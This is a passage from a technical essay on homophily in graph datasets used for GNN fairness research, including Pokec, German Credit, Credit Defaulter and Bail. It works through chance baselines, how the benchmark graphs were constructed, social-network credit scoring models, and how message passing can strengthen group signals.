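| Pokec-n | Region | 66,569 | 29% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| NBA | Nationality | 403 | 27% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Sport | Race | 3,508 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Occupation | Gender | 6,951 | 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

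All five ratios are above chance, but relative to chance, the NBA and Occupation graphs are much closer to each other than their raw ratios are. The baselines in the table use each group's share of people because the published counts do not include the number of edge ends in each group. If one group had far more contacts per person than the other, the true baseline would be different.

For Pokec this could hardly change the conclusion. Random mixing would produce a ratio of 0.95 only if the smaller region had less than 3% of the edge ends, and it has about a third of the users. For random mixing to explain the ratios in the other two graphs, one race would need more than 90% of the edge ends in the Sport graph, and one gender would need 74% in the Occupation graph. The NBA result is less certain. If the players from other countries had 17% of the edge ends, random mixing would produce a ratio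 of 0.72. Those players would then have a little more than half as many Twitter connections per person as the Americans, which is plausible.

Nearly all edges in the two Twitter graphs join people in the same sport or the same field, so both graphs have a label homophily ratio of 0.95. Their sensitive homophily ratios differ, at 0.83 and 0.62.

Small differences between published ratios for the same graph usually don't matter much. Dai and Wang's edge counts give 0.955 for Pokec-z, 0.957 for Pokec-n and 0.734 for the NBA graph. These are slightly higher than the figures from Jiang and colleagues, probably because Dai and Wang counted mutual links twice. They list 882,765 edges for Pokec-z, while Qian and colleagues list 617,958 for the same number of users. Double counting raises the ratio if mutual links stay within a group more often than one-sided links do.

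### One network, several ratios

A network has at least one sensitive homophily ratio for each sensitive attribute, because each attribute divides the same edges differently. Pokec is a good example because several teams have measured it for different purposes.

*Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (2017) splits the users by age at 31 and finds that around 92% of edges join two people in the same group. *A novel method for assessing and measuring homophily in networks* (2021) uses five age classes and keeps only mutual friendships. For gender, *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) reports a homophily ratio of 0.445 in the whole network. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a sample of users with complete profiles, which has 0.61 same-gender links for every link between a man and a woman, or a homophily ratio of 0.38.

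| Attribute | Sample | Ratio | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, two groups | Pokec-z, 67,797 users | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Age, two groups | Whole network, 1.63 million users | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Age, five groups | 1.21 million users with mutual friends | about 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Gender | Whole network, 1.63 million users | 0.445 | at least 0.50 |
| Gender | Users with complete profiles | 0.38 | 0.51 |

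The two ratios for age differ mainly because one study uses finer groups. A friendship between a 20-year-old and a 27-year-old is within a group if the only boundary is at 31, but it crosses a boundary if there is another at 25. Finer groups also lower the ratio expected by chance, but not by enough to cancel the difference. Adjusted homophily is about 0.74 with two groups and 0.31 with five.

Both values are rough. Older users may have fewer friends than younger ones, in which case the baseline of 0.69 is too low. If they had only 10% of the edge ends, the baseline would be 0.82 and adjusted homophily 0.56. Missing ages are another problem. About a third of the users in the five-class study gave no age or an implausible one, and the researchers put them in a separate class. Two users in that class count as similar even if one is 15 and the other 50, and edges within that class make up about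 a quarter of all edges within classes. The two-group study covers the whole network, so people without a stated age must be in one of its groups, probably the younger one.

With two groups of any size, the chance baseline is at least 0.5, so a gender ratio of 0.445 means that links in Pokec cross gender lines slightly more often than they would at random. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) uses a different measure of homophily and reports 0.034 for gender, in a graph of 1.2 million users, and 0.344 for age, in a graph of about 765,000. The two gender results differ on whether homophily in Pokec is slightly positive or slightly negative, but both show that it is weak.

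*Group Property Inference Attacks* reports 1.29 same-gender links for every cross-gender link in a sample of 4,039 Facebook users, a homophily ratio of 0.56. The smaller gender group is 38.7% of the sample, which makes the baseline 0.53. The sample therefore has slight gender homophily, unlike the Pokec sample, which has heterophily.

Pokec's homophily depends on the sensitive attribute, so a single figure for the whole network is not meaningful. Pokec is one of the most segregated graphs in the fairness literature when the attribute is region, but it is slightly heterophilous when the attribute is gender.

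### Why do the values differ?

Some attributes affect whom people can meet, which leads to the induced homophily described in *Origins of Homophily*. Region is an extreme case because it describes where people live. Schools have a similar effect because they group children by age. According to McPherson and colleagues, third graders in one study had 88% of their friendships within their own grade.

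The chance baseline depends on which pool of people is used. In one American survey, 34% of workplaces had only white employees. Friendships between colleagues at such a workplace are as racially uniform as chance would make them there, but far more uniform than if people drew friends at random from the whole country. McPherson and colleagues therefore warn that inbreeding homophily is not a measure of preference. It includes the effects of everything that sorts people into groups within the population, and of other traits correlated with the one under study.

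The Sport graph shows how strong this effect can be. Its adjusted homophily for race is 0.66, which the racial makeup of the two sports could explain without any preference among athletes for following others of their own race. Of the 1,763 basketball players, 1,627 are Black, and of the 1,745 baseball players, 1,627 are white. If athletes followed people in their own sport without regard to race, about 86% of the edges within basketball and 87% within baseball would join people of the same race. The actual figure for the two sports together is 86%.

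Assuming that Black and white players in each sport have similar numbers of connections, nearly all of the racial homophily in the graph thus comes from athletes following others in their own sport. Only the edges between sports, which make up just 5% of all edges, suggest any additional racial homophily. Of these, 22% join athletes of the same race, compared with 13% expected by chance.

In the Occupation graph, field explains less of the gender homophily. Among edges within a field, 62% join people of the same gender. The share expected by chance is 53% in psychology, where most people in the sample are women, and 63% in computer science, where most are men. Chance could produce the 62% only if about nine in ten of these edges were in computer science, which has just a third of the people. Between the fields, 54% of edges join people of the same gender, compared with 43% by chance. Field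 therefore doesn't account for all of the gender homophily. The rest could come from preference or from finer sorting, for instance into specialties with more women or more men.

When people befriend their friends' friends, a mild preference for similar people can produce separate social circles. Suppose Anna likes Ben and Ben likes Carl, but Anna and Carl are not friends. Anna can resolve this by befriending Carl or by dropping Ben. In the studies that McPherson and colleagues describe, children were significantly more likely to drop a friend of the other sex than to add another one. Among adults, confidants of the same race are also more likely to know each other. Friend suggestions on social media can have a similar effect by proposing contacts of existing contacts, and a list of edges does not show which ones began as suggestions.

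The kind of relationship also matters, and its effect depends on the attribute. Relatives make a person's circle more mixed by gender and age, because families contain men and women of several generations, but less mixed by race. Among people in the national survey who named no relatives as confidants, racial diversity was about a quarter of the random level, compared with less than a seventh in the full sample, and age diversity was less than half of the random level, compared with 60%. Colleagues are more mixed by race and religion than other contacts, but less mixed by gender and education. In a study of political discussion, 84% of men said they talked about politics only with other men, although husbands were also less likely than their wives to report that the couple discussed politics.

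A Twitter follow is a much weaker tie than any of these, and it can be one-sided. McPherson and colleagues report that homophily tends to be stronger between people who are connected in several ways, such as colleagues who are also friends. A lender that used phone contacts might therefore find a different homophily ratio from one that used social media links, even for the same customers.

How researchers choose a sample can also create or remove homophily. Qian and colleagues picked two sports with very different racial compositions, which is why sport accounts for so much of the racial homophily in their graph. In a graph of only the same 1,627 Black and 136 white basketball players, the chance baseline would be 0.86, and a ratio of 0.83 would be slightly below it. For the Occupation graph, they started with a random set of users and added their followers, then those followers' followers,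 up to six layers. People with many connections are more likely to enter such a sample, so its ratio may not match that of all psychologists and computer scientists on Twitter.

Pokec's regional homophily hardly changes with the sample. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) kept only users who had given both their region and their field of work, and then only the largest connected part of each graph. This reduced Pokec-z from 67,797 users to 7,659 and Pokec-n from 66,569 to 6,185, but the ratio was still 0.96 in both. (The paper reverses the usual terms, calling edges within a region "inter-group", so a reader who assumed the normal meanings would compute 0.04.) The gender ratio changes more, from 0.445 in the whole network to 0.38 among users with complete profiles.

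Surveys overstate contact between races when they ask people whether they have a friend of another race, because people search their memory for one. Asking people to list their friends first, and only then asking about each friend's race, avoids this.

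## How homophilous are financial networks, and are the benchmark graphs real networks?

Homophily is harder to measure in finance than among friends, because researchers rarely have data on both the connections between people and their finances. The graphs that fairness researchers most often use for credit, German Credit and Credit Defaulter, do not provide this data, because their edges link people with similar records, who may never have met. The same is true of Bail, a court dataset that usually accompanies them.

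### Observed ties between bank customers

In *Socioeconomic correlations and stratification in social-communication networks* (2016), Leo and Fleury linked the phone records of one million people in a Latin American country to their bank transactions. The review *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) summarises the results and identifies the country as Mexico. The researchers sorted people into nine classes by how much they spent, and found denser connections within classes than between them. The rich-club coefficient, which measures how densely the people above a given economic level are connected to one another, rose steeply with that level. People also lived closest to others of their own class, so some of this homophily may come from where they live and whom they can meet.

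The lender with its list of phone contacts has similar data, and could learn something about an applicant's class from the people the applicant calls. Class is neither the label nor a sensitive attribute in the lender's problem, though it probably correlates with both, and the study does not establish how strongly. Payments could also follow a different pattern from calls, since they are often between people of different classes, as when tenants pay landlords or employers pay staff.

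To measure sensitive homophily in payments, researchers would need to know who paid whom and the gender, race or age of both parties. Leo and Fleury point out that even data combining social ties with economic indicators is scarce. Many payments also go to shops and companies, which have no gender or race, so the ratio could only include transfers between individuals.

Peer-to-peer loans raise a further difficulty because lenders and borrowers may be quite different populations. If 70% of loans come from men and 50% go to men, random pairing would give a homophily ratio of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. A baseline that pooled lenders and borrowers would be slightly too high.

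In interbank lending networks, the nodes are banks, so the usual sensitive attributes do not apply. *Emergence of Homophily under Contextual Mechanisms* (2025) models how banks fall into groups with similar behaviour as a crisis worsens, for example when one bank creates credit while another sells assets. This theory of financial stability has no direct bearing on whether a model treats people unequally.

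Fraud detection is usually concerned with label homophily, meaning whether fraudsters connect to other fraudsters. Because fraud is rare, the raw homophily ratio barely changes with how often they do. If fraudulent accounts have 1% of all edge ends, the ratio is 0.98 when no fraudsters are connected to each other and 0.99 when half of the fraudsters' edge ends are on edges between fraudsters. Adjusted homophily rises from about −0.01 to 0.49 between the same two cases.

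None of these studies measures homophily by gender, race or age in payments or loans between people. The standard public benchmarks for fair lending record a sensitive attribute for each person, but not who pays or lends to whom.

### Why would a lender want homophily?

Some lenders have used social contacts to score applicants. In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) describe Lenddo, a company that scanned applicants' accounts on Facebook, LinkedIn and other services with their consent, and sometimes their phone activity. In their own analysis, which is theoretical, they assume that people tend to befriend others of similar creditworthiness and work out what a lender could learn from an applicant's contacts.

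In their first model, two people who meet become friends with probability e^(−d²/2), where d is the difference in their creditworthiness. The probability is 100% for identical people, 61% at a difference of 1 and 14% at a difference of 2. The lender cannot observe anyone's creditworthiness directly. It sees a noisy signal, such as a financial history, and the precision of that signal is c (one divided by the variance of its error). The lender's best estimate for person i is

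score = [c·yᵢ + (c/(c + 1))·Σⱼ yⱼ] / [c + (c/(c + 1))·n]

where yᵢ is the person's own signal, the sum runs over the signals of i's friends, and n is the number of friends. A friend's signal gets less weight than the person's own because it has two sources of error. The signal is noisy, and the friend's creditworthiness is only similar to i's.

If c is 1 and Dana has three friends, her own signal gets a weight of 0.4 and each friend's gets 0.2. Suppose her signal is +1 because she has a good record, and all her friends' signals are −1. Her score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so her friends' signals outweigh her own. Eli, who has the same record but friends with signals of +1, scores 1. The calculation resembles a round of message passing in a GCN.

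The formula's denominator is the precision of the estimate. It is 2.5 with three friends, compared with 1 for Dana's own signal alone. Contacts therefore make scores more accurate on average, even though they can make an individual's score worse.

Wei and colleagues also have a model with only two types of borrower, good and bad risks, in equal numbers. People of the same type always become friends when they meet, and people of different types do so with probability p. The lender's signal about each person is wrong with probability ε. Each friend with a good signal multiplies the odds that the applicant is a good risk by

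k = (1 − ε + εp) / (ε + (1 − ε)p)

and each friend with a bad signal divides the odds by k. The label homophily ratio of this network is 1/(1 + p), because for every friend of the same type a person has p friends of the other type on average. If signals are wrong 20% of the time, the values are:

| p | Label homophily ratio | Factor k for one friend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
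| 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Without homophily, k is 1 and the lender learns nothing from the friends' signals. With complete homophily, a friend's signal changes the odds by a factor of 4, as much as the applicant's own signal does. At a homophily ratio of 0.80, an applicant with a bad signal has a 53% chance of being a good risk if two friends have good signals, but only a 5% chance if both have bad signals.

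The homophily in these models is label homophily, and neither model includes a sensitive attribute. But suppose members of group B mostly know each other and default more often than members of group A. A reliable applicant from B will then have more contacts with bad signals than an equally reliable applicant from A, and so get a lower score. If the two groups had the same default rate and equally good signals, sensitive homophily alone would not produce this difference. INFORMS's *No credit history?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, raises the same concern about poor applicants, who are more likely to have friends with bad credit. As one remedy, it mentions giving more weight to the applicant's own behaviour. The researchers cautiously conclude that wider access to credit should outweigh the risks if regulation is appropriate.

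People may also change their friendships once they know that lenders are looking at them. In the model, they become more reluctant to befriend anyone less creditworthy than themselves. Because a friendship needs both people's consent, this reduces friendships between people of unequal creditworthiness. Label homophily rises, but everyone has fewer friends, so the credit score could become more or less accurate. If selectivity rises from 1 to a, the expected number of friends falls from N to N/√a, while each friend's signal adds ca/(c + a) to the precision of the score.

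With N = 10 and a = 2, a person has about seven friends. If individual signals are precise (c = 4), the friends' total contribution to precision rises from 8 to 9.4. If the signals are noisy (c = 0.5), it falls from 3.3 to 2.8. Network data would therefore become less useful for people with thin credit histories, whom companies like Lenddo claim to help. In the model with two types, bad risks even avoid one another, because a friendship between them would make a lender more suspicious of both.

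*Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information* (2019) builds on the same assumption, but lets people form ties over time according to the credit assessments that lenders report. The lender's scores then help create the homophily that the lender later uses as evidence. Both papers assume homophily among borrowers and do not measure it.

### How researchers built the three benchmarks

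Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, made the three graphs from ordinary tables with one row per person. German Credit has 1,000 clients of a German bank. The label is whether a client is a good or bad credit risk, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Credit Defaulter has 30,000 credit card users. The label is whether a user defaults on an upcoming payment, and the sensitive attribute is age, split at 25.

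Bail, also known as Recidivism, covers 18,876 defendants whom American state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Its sensitive attribute is race. It has nothing to do with lending, but it appears alongside the other two because Agarwal and colleagues built it the same way. Its two classes, "bail" and "no bail", are easy to misread because every defendant in the data got bail. The classes stand for whether a defendant is likely to commit a crime after release.

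None of the tables contained any connections, so the researchers computed them. They measured the distance between each pair of records and converted it into a similarity:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance)

They then connected two people if their similarity reached 80% of the maximum in German Credit, 70% in Credit Defaulter and 60% in Bail. The edges in the resulting graph therefore represent similarity.

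The choice of threshold can change the homophily ratio. Suppose Dana belongs to group A, and the four people whose records are most like hers are at distances of 1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. The first two belong to A and the other two to B. The highest similarity is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the rule uses each person's own maximum, the three thresholds give Dana different neighbours:

| Threshold | Required similarity | Dana's neighbours | Her local group ratio |
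|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | A, A | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.35 | A, A, B | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.30 | A, A, B, B | 0.50 |

Nothing about Dana or the others has changed. Researchers can also choose which ties to count in a friendship network, but they cannot create friendships by lowering a percentage.

The choice of features also affects homophily. Agarwal and colleagues list gender among the attributes of German Credit and don't say that they left it out when they defined the distance between people. If they included it, two clients of different genders are further apart for that reason alone, and the way the graph was built creates some of its gender homophily. The edges in Bail depend partly on demographic data, which raises the same question about race. Agarwal and colleagues also don't mention rescaling the data. Without rescaling, a difference of several hundred in the loan amount would overwhelm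 a difference of 1 in a yes-or-no attribute.

### What are their homophily ratios?

Qian and colleagues divide people into four classes by group and label, which gives ten types of edge. They published each type's share of the edges in all three graphs, which is enough to compute both homophily ratios and their baselines. In German Credit, the three types that join two men make up 0.059, 0.308 and 0.246 of all edges, the three that join two women make up 0.030, 0.076 and 0.085, and the four that join a man and a woman make up 0.026, 0.087, 0.036 and 0.047.

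The calculation for gender is then:

- edges between men: 0.059 + 0.308 + 0.246 = 0.613
- edges between women: 0.030 + 0.076 + 0.085 = 0.191
- edges between a man and a woman: 0.026 + 0.087 + 0.036 + 0.047 = 0.196
- sensitive homophily ratio: 0.613 + 0.191 = 0.804
- men's share of edge ends: 0.613 + 0.196/2 = 0.711
- women's share of edge ends: 0.191 + 0.196/2 = 0.289
- chance baseline: 0.711² + 0.289² = 0.589
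- adjusted homophily: (0.804 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589) = 0.52

Counting the 0.085 among edges between women depends on how one reads a misprint in the table. The heading for the eighth edge type repeats the heading for the ninth, which joins people who differ in both group and label. I take the eighth type to join members of the second group with different labels, because only then does it make sense that the same table marks it as harmful to accuracy for both classes of that group. Read literally, the heading would put the 0.085 among edges between women and men instead.

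*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports sensitive homophily ratios for the same datasets: 0.81 for German Credit, 0.97 for Credit Defaulter and 0.52 for Bail. The corrected reading gives 0.80, 0.96 and 0.52, which are closer to the reported ratios than the 0.72, 0.95 and 0.46 from the literal reading.

| Graph and sensitive attribute | Smaller group | Sensitive ratio | Chance baseline | Adjusted sensitive homophily | Label ratio | Adjusted label homophily |
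|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 31% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Credit Defaulter, age | 9% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Bail, race | 49% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

After adjusting for chance, German Credit and Credit Defaulter are about equally homophilous, although their raw ratios are 0.80 and 0.96. Younger users make up 9% of the people in Credit Defaulter but have only 5% of the edge ends. About 58% of those ends lead to other younger users, so their neighbourhoods are much more mixed than one would expect from a ratio of 0.96, though still far from random.

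Bail has almost no racial homophily. Zhu and colleagues report a sensitive homophily ratio of 0.52 for it, just above the chance baseline of 0.50. This figure does not fit their claim that all three graphs have a high sensitive homophily ratio, so that message passing can make unfairness worse. It also does not fit their statement elsewhere that neighbours in Bail are more likely to differ in race than to share it.

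In German Credit, neighbours often have the same gender, but the edges hardly depend on credit risk, the label the model has to predict. Credit Defaulter is similar, with slightly more label homophily. In Bail, the edges depend strongly on the label and hardly at all on race. Anyone who compares results across these datasets is therefore comparing graphs that differ in both kinds of homophily, as well as in subject, size and features.

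### Different versions under the same name

The name of a benchmark does not always identify one graph. Agarwal and colleagues list 1,436,858 edges for Credit Defaulter, and Qian and colleagues list 1,421,858. This discrepancy is harmless. For each of the three datasets, the two counts differ by exactly half the number of nodes, as expected if Agarwal and colleagues counted each node's connection to itself as half an edge.

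A larger difference appears in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (Li and Liu, 2024), which lists only 152,377 edges for Credit Defaulter, although its counts for the other two datasets match those of Agarwal and colleagues. Each person has about 95 neighbours on average with 1.42 million edges but only about 10 with 152,377, so a GCN would average over very different sets of people in the two versions. The sensitive ratio of 0.96 is for the larger version and may not hold for the smaller one.

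Zhu and colleagues give sizes that match neither version. Their table lists 3,327 nodes and 4,552 edges for Credit Defaulter, and 19,717 nodes and 44,324 edges for Bail. The citation networks Citeseer and Pubmed have these same node counts, so the figures probably come from an old table. The homophily ratios beside them, however, seem to describe the right datasets, since they agree closely with the edge shares.

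Qian and colleagues created new versions of the graphs because they considered the original edges uninformative. For "New German" they deleted 4,000 random edges between people of the same gender with different labels, and added 2,500 between people with the same gender and label. The label homophily ratio rose from 0.59 to 0.75, while the gender ratio stayed close to 0.80. Their changes to Bail raised its racial homophily ratio from 0.52 to 0.66, and its adjusted homophily from 0.04 to 0.31. Both versions of Bail contain the same defendants and records, but the original graph is racially mixed and the new one is moderately segregated.

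### What can these graphs show about lending?

The people, features and outcomes in the two credit datasets are real, so researchers can use them to test whether a GNN treats groups differently on a given graph. The graphs also resemble what a lender would get if it compared each applicant with similar past customers. The gender homophily of German Credit would matter directly to such a lender. Women are only 31% of the clients, but two thirds of their edge ends lead to other women, so a woman's prediction would depend largely on other women's records.

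The graphs are much less suitable for studying whether an applicant's acquaintances help predict repayment. In the models of Wei and colleagues, a friend's financial history gives the lender information that the applicant's own file lacks. In a similarity graph, the model already has the features that determine the edges. A neighbour's label can still be informative, but in German Credit neighbours share a label only slightly more often than they would by chance. Qian and colleagues argue that such edges mostly repeat the features, and in their tests on the three original graphs, an MLP generally did about as well as a GCN or better.

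The ratios also don't measure how segregated borrowers or defendants are in their social lives. Of the traits McPherson and colleagues reviewed, race divides Americans' personal networks the most, yet adjusted racial homophily in Bail is only 0.04. A graph of the defendants' actual friendships would probably show far more. Bail therefore doesn't test whether a model treats Black and white defendants alike in a racially segregated network.

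## How does averaging over neighbours strengthen group differences?

Averaging over neighbours brings the mean values of two groups closer together, but it can make the groups easier to tell apart because it also reduces the differences between individuals within each group. If people have enough contacts in their own group, these individual differences shrink faster than the difference between the group means.

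### Two equal groups

Suppose the lender's applicants form two groups of equal size. Group A has five months of savings on average and group B has three. Within each group, savings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two months. The averages are only one standard deviation apart, so the groups overlap a great deal. Someone who guessed each applicant's group from savings alone would be right 69% of the time.

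Every applicant has ten contacts, eight of them in their own group, so the sensitive homophily ratio h is 0.8. As with Dana and Eli, a round of message passing replaces each person's savings with the average over that person and their contacts. For a member of A, the average covers nine people from A and two from B, and for a member of B it is the other way round:

- mean for A: (9 × 5 + 2 × 3)/11 = 4.64 months
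- mean for B: (9 × 3 + 2 × 5)/11 = 3.36 months

The gap has fallen from 2 months to 1.27. But an average of 11 independent values has a standard deviation of 2/√11 = 0.60 months, so the gap is now 2.1 standard deviations. Guesses based on the averages would be right 85% of the time.

The same calculation works for any number of contacts d and any ratio h. One round multiplies the gap between the group means by

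gap multiplier = (1 + d(2h − 1)) / (d + 1)

The 1 in the numerator is the person's own value. Each contact in the same group adds another 1, and each contact in the other group subtracts 1. The variance within each group is divided by d + 1. How visible the groups are depends on the squared gap relative to the variance, which one round multiplies by

signal factor = (1 + d(2h − 1))² / (d + 1)

With ten contacts, the results are:

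| Sensitive homophily ratio h | Gap multiplier | Signal factor | Correct guesses (69% before averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 4.5 | 85% |
| 0.62 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 56% |
| 0.28 | −0.31 | 1.05 | 70% |
| 0.20 | −0.45 | 2.3 | 77% |
| 0.00 | −0.82 | 7.4 | 91% |

Averaging strengthens the group signal when the homophily ratio h is above about 0.62. Between 0.28 and 0.62 it weakens the signal, and at 0.5, where people mix at random, little of it remains. The signal disappears at 0.45, because the values of contacts from the other group then exactly cancel the person's own value and those of contacts from the same group.

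When h falls below 0.28, the groups become easier to tell apart again, even though the graph is not segregated. Their means are now in the opposite order. At h = 0.2, members of A average 3.5 months after message passing and members of B average 4.5. A model can learn this reversed pattern as easily as the original one.

The chance baseline in this example is 0.5, so 2h − 1 is the adjusted homophily. The signal factor therefore depends on how far the graph is from random mixing and on the number of contacts.

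### More contacts and more rounds

People with many contacts need less homophily for averaging to reveal their group. Setting the signal factor to 1 and solving for h gives the two thresholds:

- upper threshold: 1/2 + 1/(2(√(d + 1) + 1))
- lower threshold: 1/2 − 1/(2(√(d + 1) − 1))

| Contacts | Signal grows if h is below | Signal grows if h is above | Signal factor at h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
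| 3 | never | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 37 |

In the Sport graph, athletes have 78 neighbours on average and the homophily ratio for race is 0.83, which gives a signal factor of about 35. In the Occupation graph, people have about 13 neighbours and the ratio for gender is 0.62, so the factor is only about 1.2. In the Bail graph, the ratio for race is 0.52, so averaging weakens the signal even for people with 100 neighbours. These estimates are rough because the number of neighbours varies a lot from person to person.

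*Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021) proves a related result about labels. In its random graphs, one round of averaging lets a linear rule separate two classes whose means are much too close to separate using the features alone. Averaging reduces the required distance between the means by a factor of roughly the square root of the average number of contacts. This requires enough edges and clearly different connection rates within and between classes. The paper divides that difference by the sum of the two rates, which for two classes of equal size again gives 2h − 1. It also warns that averaging can do harm when the features are clear and the edges are mostly noise.

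A second round of message passing, which adds contacts of contacts, reduces the gap in the savings example to 0.81 months and the standard deviation to 0.26. The gap is therefore 3.1 standard deviations, and the signal factor over both rounds is 9.6. These figures hold only if a person's contacts don't know each other. If they do, the second round includes many of the same people again and removes less noise.

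The gain does not continue indefinitely. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls the shrinking gap between groups "mixing" and the shrinking noise "denoising". It finds both effects in real graphs when nodes are grouped by label, and reports that denoising levels off after a few rounds. Further rounds mainly pull the groups together.

When segregation is complete (h = 1), the gap multiplier is 1, so the gap between groups never shrinks, while differences within each group fade with every round. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of eigenvectors, which here are patterns of values across the nodes that repeated averaging shrinks at fixed rates. Patterns that change little from neighbour to neighbour fade most slowly. In a segregated graph, group membership is close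 to such a pattern, so it can persist through many rounds of averaging that remove more useful differences between individuals.

### What do Jiang and colleagues prove?

Many papers explain unfairness in GNNs by saying that neighbours from the same group make that group's members more alike. Jiang and colleagues call this explanation heuristic because it does not specify how much homophily is needed. They address that question with two theorems about random graphs in which each edge forms independently, with a probability that depends only on the two people's groups. The features follow a normal distribution with a different mean for each group. The second theorem also assumes that the groups have the same spread before averaging.

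The first theorem concerns the mutual information between features and group, which is how much the features reveal about a person's group. Since this is hard to calculate, Jiang and colleagues derive an upper bound:

information ≤ −(1 − c) ln[(1 − c) + c·exp(−D₁₂)] − c ln[c + (1 − c)·exp(−D₂₁)]

Here c is one group's share of the nodes, and D₁₂ and D₂₁ measure how much the two groups' feature distributions differ (their Kullback–Leibler divergences). The paper defines "bias" as the value of this bound.

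In the savings example, both divergences equal half the ratio of the squared gap to the variance. A person's savings provide about 0.16 bits of information about their group, where 1 bit would be certainty, and the upper bound is 0.32 bits. After one round of averaging, the information rises to about 0.52 bits and the bound to 0.85. Both rise in this case because both depend only on that ratio. In more complicated cases, a higher upper bound does not prove that the features reveal more.

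The second theorem states when averaging raises the bound. A sufficient condition is

(ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of people in the average for a member of each group, including the member. The shares of the two groups' averages that come from people in the first group are ν₁ and ν₂. With equal groups, ν₁ − ν₂ is the gap multiplier and both ζ's are d + 1, so the condition is simply that the signal factor exceeds 1. (The formulas in the paper's main text contain misprints. This reading follows the derivation in its appendix.) Jiang and colleagues discuss only high ratios, but because the condition squares the difference, strong heterophily can satisfy it too. For unequal groups, the bound may also rise when the condition fails.

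The proof assumes that everyone's neighbourhood has exactly the expected mix of groups. In a random graph, some members of A would have six contacts in A and others ten, which adds variation within the group. With the savings figures and ten contacts each, this variation lowers the signal factor at h = 0.8 from 4.5 to 3.9 and moves the upper threshold from 0.62 to 0.63. The correction is larger when the original gap between the groups is larger. With a gap of two standard deviations, the factor would fall to 2.8.

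A more serious limitation is the assumption that edges depend on features only through group membership. In similarity graphs such as German Credit, neighbours have similar records by construction. Averaging eleven nearly identical records removes little noise and barely changes the gap, so the signal factor can be far from the formula's prediction.

#### Density and group balance

Jiang and colleagues conclude that bias increases with the number of nodes and with density, the share of possible pairs that have an edge. Both do so by increasing the number of contacts. More contacts lower the upper threshold, as the table above shows, but they do not always strengthen the signal. At h = 0.55, the factor is 0.36 with 10 contacts, 0.52 with 30 and 1.2 with 100, so only people with very many contacts become easier to classify. At h = 0.5, extra contacts only weaken the signal further.

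They also conclude that bias increases when the groups are closer in size, but they hold the raw homophily ratio fixed while they change the group sizes. With a ratio of 0.8, an average of ten contacts and equal groups, the left side of the condition is 4.5. If one group makes up only 20% of the nodes, the left side falls to 0.72 and the condition fails. But the adjusted homophily also falls, from 0.60 to 0.20, because a ratio of 0.8 is not far above chance for groups of these sizes. If the smaller group made up 10%, the same ratio would mean slight heterophily. So balance does not necessarily increase bias in itself, since balanced groups are more segregated at the same raw ratio.

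Simulations by Jiang and colleagues agree with the theory. The main setting had 10,000 nodes, with an edge between one pair in a thousand, so people had about ten contacts, as in the savings example. Message passing generally increased the parity gap more when the sensitive homophily ratio was higher, and also when the graph was denser, larger or more balanced. The simulated features depended only on the group, so the simulations test whether the group signal grows, but not whether a model trained to predict something else would use it.

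### A bound that leaves out the noise

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, also relate homophily to the difference between groups. In their theorem, the distance between the two groups' mean representations after one round is

‖(2χ − 1) W Δμ‖

where Δμ is the original difference in means and W contains the model's weights. Their homophily χ counts the person as one of their own neighbours. In the savings example χ is 9/11, or 0.82, so 2χ − 1 is 0.64, the same as the gap multiplier. Limiting the size of the weights then gives an upper bound on the distance, which is the basis of their method for making a GNN fairer.

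Wang and colleagues infer that lower homophily reduces bias. Yet 2χ − 1 is never greater than 1, so for given weights, averaging cannot move the group means further apart than they would be without edges. By this measure, even a completely segregated graph would do no harm. Averaging makes the groups easier to distinguish by reducing noise. The proof calculates how much the variance shrinks, but the theorem covers only the means.

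The printed bound also fails when χ is below 0.5, because it becomes negative and a distance cannot be negative. Taking the absolute value of 2χ − 1 fixes this, but then lowering homophily reduces the distance only until χ reaches 0.5, and below that the distance grows again.

In their experiments on German Credit, some features that had little correlation with gender became highly correlated with it after averaging, whereas the correlations in Credit Defaulter changed little. Averaging also strengthens correlations in the derivation for two equal groups. At h = 0.8 with ten contacts, one round of averaging raises the correlation between savings and group from 0.45 to 0.73. A correlation of only 0.10 would rise to 0.21, so a lender who checked for such correlations before message passing could miss a feature that matters afterwards.

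To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the four features in German Credit that were most correlated with gender, measuring the correlations either before or after averaging. A GCN had a parity gap of 11.4 points when they used the correlations before averaging, and 8.3 when they used those after. The second choice also reduced the gap of an MLP, which does no averaging, from 8.3 to 6.6 points, so part of the improvement must have another cause.

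### From a group signal to an unfair prediction

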